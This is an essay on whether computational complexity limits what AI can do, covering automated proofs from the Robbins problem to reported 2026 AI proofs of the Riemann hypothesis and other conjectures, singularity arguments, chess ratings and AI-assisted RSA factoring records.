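In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. They gave each number a true-or-false variable for its colour and wrote two conditions for each triple, one to prevent it from being all red and one to prevent it from being all blue. A satisfiability solver found a colouring for 7,824 and proved that none exists for 7,825. After simplification, the larger instance had 3,745 variables, which allow about 10^1127 colourings.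 The solver excluded nearly all of them in large groups, but it still used about four years of processor time and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

The Robbins problem asks whether three particular equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steven Winker had shown that they are enough if they imply that "x or y" equals x for some x and y. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found a 13-line derivation of this fact. The successful run took eight days and more than 2.6 million attempts to rewrite an equation, after weeks of failed runs with other settings.

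Dean and Naibo argue that famous open questions are different, because many of them are about every number. The Riemann hypothesis is an example, although its usual statement doesn't look like one. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it states that apart from the negative even numbers, all the points where this function equals zero have real part 1/2. Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if

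σ(n) ≤ H + e^H ln H

for every n from 1 upwards. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side about 28.32. A program could disprove the hypothesis by finding an n for which the inequality fails, but it could never prove the hypothesis by checking one n after another.

Dean and Naibo write that mathematicians have historically settled such questions with analogies, methods from apparently unrelated fields, or new abstract theories. They thought automated systems could not yet reason this way. They expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and thought a computer solution to a high-profile problem might still be a long way off.

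### From the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

The first major results of 2026 were compatible with this account. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map if, in a precise sense, it doesn't flatten or fold space near any point. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that the counterexample fits into one social media post. Confirming it only requires calculating a determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, said this was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do, because checking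 large numbers of polynomials is hard for people but not for machines.

The cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the same month, fits less well. It states that if closing any one road never cuts a network in two, some collection of closed loops covers each road exactly twice. (No loop can use a road whose closure would cut the network in two.) In a triangular pyramid, for example, the borders of the four faces cover each of the six edges twice. When a network is drawn flat without crossings, the borders of its regions usually work too, but many networks can't be drawn that way.

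A computer can settle the question for any one network, because there are only finitely many collections to try. But the conjecture is about every network, so checking networks one by one could only have disproved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that 64 parallel copies of the model took just under an hour. According to Charter 97's *ChatGPT доказал 50-летнюю гипотезу из теории графов* (2026), OpenAI had told them to keep going even if the problem seemed unsolvable, and to allow at least eight hours.

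In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In October it released 706 significant results at once, and on 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. Dean and Naibo had named both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as examples of substantial open questions.

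The Riemann proof came from six weeks of work by Alpöge and an internal version of Claude. Their timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and ends on 16 November. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. Number theory gives an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. The bound holds throughout a series of ranges that lie further and further out along the number line.
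2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, these sums would eventually break the bound, so there is no such zero.
3. The relevant zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right of this line, there are none to the left, and they must all lie on it.

The first stage is the difficult one. It is modelled on an argument by Sergei Stepanov for a setting where functions on a curve replace whole numbers, and where mathematicians proved the corresponding hypothesis long ago. Stepanov's argument counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he suggested where to look for a substitute and that Claude then proposed chains of about √X "theta lifts" for a sum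 over numbers up to X. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

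### Two counterexamples that no search could confirm

Two results from the first week of December disproved conjectures, as the Jacobian formula did, but nobody could confirm them with a short calculation.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space, maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. (The subspace must contain more than the zero point, and the problem concerns complex spaces that a countable set of points can approximate.) On 2 December Anthropic published a transformation, found by an internal Claude model, that has no such subspace. The paper is only five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). Verifying the result requires a proof, because there are infinitely many subspaces to rule out.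 *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the Lean version of this proof through three checkers, all of which accepted it.

The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions stated that any smooth space that can be stretched continuously into a four-dimensional sphere can also be turned into one smoothly, without creating any corners or creases. On 4 December OpenAI published six papers by an internal model that disprove it. The main paper compares the spaces by their *Khovanov homology*, an algebraic description that smooth maps leave unchanged. As 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) explains, the new spaces have a different Khovanov homology from the ordinary sphere, so one calculation rules out all the maps. Trying smooth maps one after another could never rule them all out. The papers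 total about 465 pages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*. The Lean proof that a counterexample exists instead uses gauge theory, a set of techniques borrowed from physics.

| Statement | Year | Could a program prove it by trying cases one by one? | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Robbins equations define a Boolean algebra | 1996 | Yes, by trying derivations | 13 lines, after Winker's result |
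| Some n forces a triple of one colour | 2016 | Yes | 200 terabytes |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false | 2026 | Yes | One short formula |
| Every suitable network has a cycle double cover | 2026 | No | Short |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 2026 | No | 17 million lines of Lean |
| Some transformation has no invariant subspace | 2026 | No | 5 pages |
| The smooth Poincaré conjecture is false | 2026 | No | 177 pages in the main paper |

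### Which premise failed?

The 2026 results don't affect the theorems behind premise 2, or premise 3, which is only about arbitrary instances. But the conclusion is about the questions mathematicians ask. Only the second half of premise 1 connects those questions to arbitrary instances, by assuming that the complexity of the whole problem accurately measures difficulty in practice. The 2026 results are strong evidence against that assumption.

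Undecidability was always a doubtful measure of this kind. If a statement has no proof, a program searching for one may run forever, and no general method can determine when to stop it. If a proof exists, the search will eventually find it, and the difficulty is how long that takes. Gödel's 1956 question about finding proofs of at most n symbols is closer to what mathematicians do. That problem is NP-complete, but NP-completeness, like undecidability, is only a worst-case result.

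Logical form also turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. Dean and Naibo classify the Robbins problem as simple because it is a question of whether a derivation exists. Whether the Riemann hypothesis has a derivation from the axioms of set theory is a question of the same simple form. They acknowledge this but don't think it matters much. The difference between the two cases is that Gödel's completeness theorem guaranteed a derivation if the Robbins equations were sufficient, whereas the Riemann hypothesis could have been true without a proof. Logical form can therefore show whether a search is sure to end, but not how long it will take.

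A blind search couldn't have found even the five-page proof about invariant subspaces, which counts against the claim that computers succeed by brute force. Five pages contain about 15,000 characters. If only one character in ten involved a real choice, and each choice had only two options, there would be 2^1500, or about 10^451, possible texts. Unless correct proofs were extraordinarily common among them, no computer could find one by trying texts one by one.

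Dean and Naibo use "brute force" more broadly, for any procedure that generates candidates and tests them. They apply it to FunSearch, a 2023 system in which a language model wrote about 2.5 million short programs to find large sets of points with no three in a line. In one case there were about 10^1975 possible sets, so the model's suggestions must have been much better than blind guesses. If this is brute force, so is the work of a mathematician who tries one idea after another, and calling a method brute force no longer implies that it will fail on deep problems. The Riemann proof also adapts an argument from an analogous setting and draws on distant parts of mathematics to count primes, which are the methods Dean and Naibo thought automated systems lacked.

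None of these results shows how the work grows with the length of a proof, since nobody has tested the models on a series of open problems that differ only in size. But most of the progress must have come from better guidance rather than faster computers. Understanding AI dates the first AI solution of a somewhat famous problem, Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, to exactly six months before the Riemann proof. If the work of finding a proof grows exponentially with its length, even a tenfold increase in computing power over those six months would have made little difference.

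### Were these the easy problems?

A defender of the argument could say that AI has solved only those open problems that had accessible proofs. This view has some support. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, described the cycle double cover proof as short and elementary, and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. According to The Decoder, Bloom suspects that people tried the obvious approach, saw it fail and gave up, while the model kept trying small variations. He expects more results of this kind, but thinks that such problems are probably only a small proportion of the total and that nobody can identify them in advance. Andrew Sutherland of MIT similarly suggested to reporters in July that many problems have a reputation for extreme difficulty only because few people have worked on them.

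This explanation was reasonable in July, but it is hard to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had studied intensively since 1859. People had also named it in advance as a test for machines. Dean and Naibo quote a 1992 prediction that automated reasoning would one day settle it. Few expected this to happen soon. Mowshowitz reports that 35 days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof might come in 2050.

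As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof also did more than combine well-known ideas in a new way. In the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many ideas people had already toyed with, but his first impression was that the full proof used completely different ones.

The proof's length is harder to interpret. Computational Complexity (2026) explains that formal proofs are longer than ordinary ones, by a ratio called the de Bruijn factor. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively. A short proof may therefore exist, but that would not have made it easy to find. For example, a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem existed in principle the whole time mathematicians were looking for one.

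Another possible defence is that companies announce successes more readily than failures. They have also announced successes that weren't real. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that were already published, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. The formal proofs of 2026 rule out errors of logic, but they don't show how often the models fail.

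Anthropic did publish one failure. In August it asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude couldn't, although it improved a related bound. The proof came three months later, with a human mathematician's help, so one system's failure is weak evidence of what the next can do.

A failure rate can't be calculated from a single case or from a count of successes alone. OpenAI's 706 results would be about 71 per cent of a thousand attempts, but only 0.7 per cent of a hundred thousand. Even the lower rate could amount to a large reduction in difficulty, since many of these problems had been open for decades. If each attempt took an hour, as the cycle double cover proof did, a group of AI agents would work for about 140 hours for each problem solved.

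## What does the argument imply for the power of general AI?

The AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 had no fast method for solving every problem, so a machine can be very capable even though every lower bound applies to it. Those who argue from complexity to limits on AI mostly accept this. The AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, interviewed in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, was certain that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, though much harder to build than enthusiasts thought. Both were arguing against a *singularity*, in which machines design ever better machines and intelligence grows unchecked.

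### Can machines keep designing better machines?

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives several reasons to doubt that there will be a technological singularity, including computational complexity. He points out that even exponential progress in computing is not enough to solve some problems. Suppose a problem takes 2^(2^n) steps and computers double in speed every two years. Going from n = 5 to n = 6 raises the number of steps from 2^32 to 2^64, so it takes 64 years before computers can solve the larger problem in the same time. Going from n = 6 to n = 7 takes another 128 years.

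Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI often solves such problems in practice with heuristics. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to find good approximate solutions to some classes of problems. The results on exam timetables and 3SAT support this claim if P ≠ NP. But they are also worst-case results, and nobody has shown that a machine must solve such instances to improve its own design.

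Naam's argument is about the design work itself. He made it in two guest blog posts, and Hertling (2014) replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*. The first post contains the N² calculation, in which an AI twice as intelligent as its makers can design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

This calculation assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can build only a mind of intelligence 1, which contradicts its starting point, where a team of intelligence 1 builds a mind of intelligence 2. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the simpler objection that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent mind with almost no effort.

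Naam's second post uses a more consistent model, which one of his readers put into a spreadsheet. Intelligence now means the ability to do AI research, and a designer of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a mind of intelligence N grows as N^p, a mind of intelligence x can build one of intelligence 2x^(1/p). With p = 2, successive minds have intelligence 2, 2.8, 3.4 and so on, which approach 4 but never reach it. For any p above 1, the limit is 2^(p/(p−1)).

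| Difficulty of building a mind of intelligence N | First three minds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| N | 2, 4, 8 | None |
| N^1.1 | 2, 3.8, 6.7 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 2, 3.2, 4.3 | 8 |
| N² | 2, 2.8, 3.4 | 4 |
| N³ | 2, 2.5, 2.7 | 2.8 |
| e^N | 2, 2.7, 3.0 | 3.1 |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. This is true in this model, but the limit on improvement can be very high. If the difficulty grows as N^1.1, improvement stops only when the machine is 2,048 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. Gwern makes the same point in general terms, arguing that the important question is how far above human level the improvements end, not whether they go on forever.

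In the model, every generation also has the same amount of computing power. If each designer instead has twice as much as the one before, successive minds have intelligence 2, 4, 8 and 16, even when the difficulty grows as N². If the difficulty grows as e^N, the same doubling eventually adds only about 0.7 to intelligence per generation.

So the outcome depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody knows. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes a similar analysis of software research, in which progress keeps accelerating if the returns to research exceed a threshold, and otherwise slows down. Complexity theory can't supply the growth rate, because a lower bound needs an exactly defined problem, and "build a mind of intelligence N" isn't exactly defined.

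### Is the first general intelligence too hard to find?

People interested in AI safety have circulated a related argument that is meant to define the problem precisely. Suppose a formal measure scores every program by how intelligently it behaves. Designing a general AI then means finding a program of at most n bits with a high score. This resembles an NP-complete problem because anyone who solved it could use the resulting program to solve many other problems. The argument's supporters conjecture that the time needed to find such a program grows exponentially with its length.

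Proponents of the argument don't think a general AI program would have to run slowly, since human brains work well enough, but they do have to explain how evolution found the brain. They answer that evolution was lucky, because even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere in a large enough universe, and observers exist only in the places where it happened. If they are right, engineers would do better to copy the brain than to design a mind from scratch.

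The comparison with NP-complete problems is only an analogy, because nobody has supplied a reduction. The Ingenia theorem does have one, but it covers a different task. The conjecture also concerns finding the best program of each length as the length increases, while engineers need one program that is good enough.

The appeal to luck is the least convincing part. Evolution kept small improvements and built on them. A blind search, by contrast, would have had 2^(6 billion) candidates to try, because the human genome holds about six billion bits. The many animals of intermediate intelligence suggest that small improvements led most of the way to the human brain. A single lucky step is still possible, but complexity theory doesn't require one.

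### From hard problems to small consequences

An argument that AI will be weak needs premises about rewards as well as running times. Gwern reconstructs this argument in eight steps and considers each of the first five questionable or false.

| Step | Gwern's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve are in hard complexity classes. | This usually assumes exact answers in the worst case. Agents can approximate, specialise or change the task. |
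| 2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes. | Programs solve very large practical instances. |
| 3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals. | Better code, special hardware and more computers can make a large difference. |
| 4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards. | In a competition, a small lead can win everything. |
| 5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences. | Small advantages accumulate. |
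| 6. So an AI that became the best agent would have small long-term consequences. | This depends on the first five steps. |
| 7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do. | People can copy software, and billions of merely human-level AIs would transform society. |
| 8. So AI will have small consequences overall. | This depends on steps 6 and 7. |

The evidence against the first two steps is strong. Besides the long tours and industrial formulas, Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen on turning planning tasks into satisfiability problems. One satellite task produced a formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million conditions. Rintanen's planner solved it in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single guess.

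Gwern also quotes Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, who argued that provably hard problems would always leave work for human mathematicians. Myhrvold gave chess and Go as examples of what machines had already mastered. But when generalized to boards of any size, those games are at least as hard, in the same technical sense, as many of the problems he expected to keep mathematicians in work.

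The objection to step 3 is weaker. For a task that requires 2^n steps, a thousandfold gain in computing power raises the largest solvable n by only about ten. Where a better method exists, it can raise n by far more. If a person's method takes 2^n steps and a machine's takes 1.1^n, the machine can solve problems about seven times as large with the same amount of computation.

Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, calls it a "forehead-bangingly common misunderstanding" that P ≠ NP would prevent computers from replacing mathematicians. He remarks that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours. In his view, P ≠ NP suggests only that robots, once they overtake us, will also lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery. The Riemann proof illustrates this, since it came from a system that had failed at the same problem three months earlier.

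### When a slight lead is enough

Step 4 is the weakest link, and chess shows why. Chess players' strength is measured by Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. In 1982 Ken Thompson reported on games between versions of his chess machine Belle that looked different numbers of moves ahead. Each extra move by one side was worth roughly 200 rating points on average. With well-ordered alpha-beta search, each such move multiplies the work by about six.

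| Extra moves of look-ahead | Work | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 6 | 76% | 91% |
| 2 | 40 | 91% | 99% |
| 3 | 250 | 97% | 99.97% |

(The last column treats the expected score as the chance of winning each game, with no draws.) Here the work grows exponentially with depth, as the old argument requires. A program that searches three moves deeper than its rival has solved only a slightly larger problem, but it wins almost every match. Gwern does the same calculation for Magnus Carlsen at his peak and the 2016 version of the program Komodo, which was rated 476 points higher. Komodo could expect 94 per cent of the points in a game and would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

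A small lead isn't always worth so much. In Thompson's tests, the gain from each extra move of depth shrank as the search got deeper. Gwern also suggests that a shipping company would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency from its route planning. That may be true of a whole logistics network with uncertain traffic and demand, but shorter tours alone would add little. Helsgaun's first South Korean tour was only 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest possible, so a rival with the optimal tour could hardly have charged less.

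Gwern disputes step 5, arguing that small advantages build up over many decisions. Suppose a project succeeds only if all 100 of its steps go right. An agent that succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time completes 13 per cent of such projects, while one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time completes 37 per cent, nearly three times as many.

Gwern also compares people with cats. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Gwern thinks the returns to extra neurons must diminish steeply, yet people, unlike cats, have remade the planet. The comparison is loose, because nobody has measured cats and people on a common scale of intelligence, and much of what people achieve depends on language and cooperation. But it does show that extra computation can have enormous consequences even when its returns diminish.

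### Factoring

Exponential growth is a real obstacle when only an exact answer will do, as in guessing a password, and especially when an opponent can choose the problem instance. Cryptography depends on both conditions. Exponential growth matters less in chess, where a slightly better move can win a game.

In the RSA system, a user multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone who can recover the primes from N can read messages meant for that user. Because the user chooses the primes at random, N lacks the kind of structure that makes industrial formulas easy to solve.

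The best known method for ordinary computers and large numbers of this kind is the *number field sieve*. It looks for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. Then N divides (x − y)(x + y), and x − y often shares a factor with N. For example, 10² and 3² both leave 9 when divided by 91, so 91 divides 7 × 13, which gives both factors. For large N, the program has to combine billions of partial relations to find such a pair. The standard estimate of the total work is

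exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

apart from a factor in the exponent that changes slowly.

| Bits in N | Estimated work | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 1 | Record from February 2020 |
| 862 | 2.6 | Record from 3 September 2026 |
| 896 | 6.7 | Record from 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 | 200 | Older keys |
| 2,048 | 2.3 × 10^11 | Minimum for keys in current practice |

Factoring the 829-bit number took 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit number with the help of the company's AI agent Devin, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The calculation ran for about two weeks and used about 4,900 days of GPU time, worth roughly $414,000. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored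 an 896-bit number using Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Lu used no new algorithm. The agents helped rewrite and tune existing software for graphics processors, which Lu estimates made the main stage, collecting the relations, about ten times cheaper. At this size, a tenfold saving in the whole calculation adds about 80 bits, more than the entire rise from 829 to 896. But a 2,048-bit number would need about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one, and offsetting that would take more than ten further tenfold savings.

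Users can also respond by choosing longer keys. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the usual estimates of an attacker's work as 2^112 operations for a 2,048-bit key and 2^144 for a 4,096-bit key. Doubling the key length therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about four billion, but with standard methods it makes decryption only about eight times slower for the user. A far more intelligent attacker would still face this imbalance unless a much better algorithm exists.

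Nobody has proved that condition. No useful lower bound for factoring is known, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not supply one, because researchers don't believe factoring is NP-hard. A large enough quantum computer could factor in polynomial time using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. No known theorem rules out such a method, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the paper people were waiting for was not about RSA.

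A polynomial-time algorithm for breaking RSA wouldn't necessarily threaten encrypted messages. According to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?*, an algorithm that takes n^10 steps for an n-bit key would need 41 million years to break a 2,048-bit key at a billion billion steps a second.

Mathematicians have proved upper bounds, which guarantee that an algorithm takes no more than a certain time. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a bound of about exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)) for a randomised algorithm that factors a number N. The estimate for the number field sieve is lower, but it rests on unproved assumptions. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that on 25 November Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic of a bound with the same form as the sieve's, but with a constant of 105 instead of 1.923. Because this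 constant is so large, the new bound is lower than the 1992 bound only for numbers of more than about 60 trillion bits, ignoring smaller terms.

Five days later, Anthropic weakened another assumption that cryptographers rely on. Some newer encryption standards use problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, because researchers think that even quantum computers can't solve them quickly. A Claude model found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, its running time grows quasi-polynomially, which is far slower than exponentially, if the problems grow in a certain way. At the key sizes people use, however, even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough, and existing attacks are much faster, so no current key became easier to break. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found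 A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the result lowers its long-term confidence in this type of lattice.

An attacker may also be able to avoid the hard problem, and a lower bound for factoring, if somebody proved one, would not prevent this. A team from San Diego and Nancy found an attack on "textbook" RSA, a simple version that some services still use. If a device holding the key answers billions of queries chosen by the attacker, the attacker's work for a 2,048-bit key falls from 2^112 operations to 2^90. Gwern lists cruder methods that intelligence agencies have used, such as tampering with computers in the post, stealing keys and forcing companies to hand them over.

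### An impossibility claim that does not rest on cost

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than Walsh or Naam and claim that machines will never have general intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment. Their argument is unrelated to search, and they write that it "is not a claim about computational speed or hardware".

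The formal part of their argument concerns *ergodic* processes, in which the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble studied by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting amount. But a typical player, with fifty wins and fifty losses, has only half a per cent of the original money left. The average is high because a few players become extremely rich.

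Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour is also non-ergodic and that past data therefore can't reliably represent future situations. The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. If the distribution keeps changing, a system can do well in training and tests but still fail in use.

Neither an infinitely fast computer nor a proof that P = NP would overcome this objection, so complexity lower bounds don't support it. Showing that a method isn't guaranteed to work is also not enough, because it may still work. People learn from the past in the same changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains are purely physical. They reply that nobody could build a complete model of a brain. But a machine might match what people can do without reproducing how they do it, just as AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape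 without simulating how it folds.

Landgrebe and Smith also make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on material unlike anything in their training data, and want evaluations that constantly introduce new material. The Riemann proof, published six weeks after their paper, is strong evidence against the prediction in mathematics, since no one had written such a proof before. They could answer that mathematics follows explicit rules, while the abilities they consider most important, such as conversation and spontaneous adaptation, do not.
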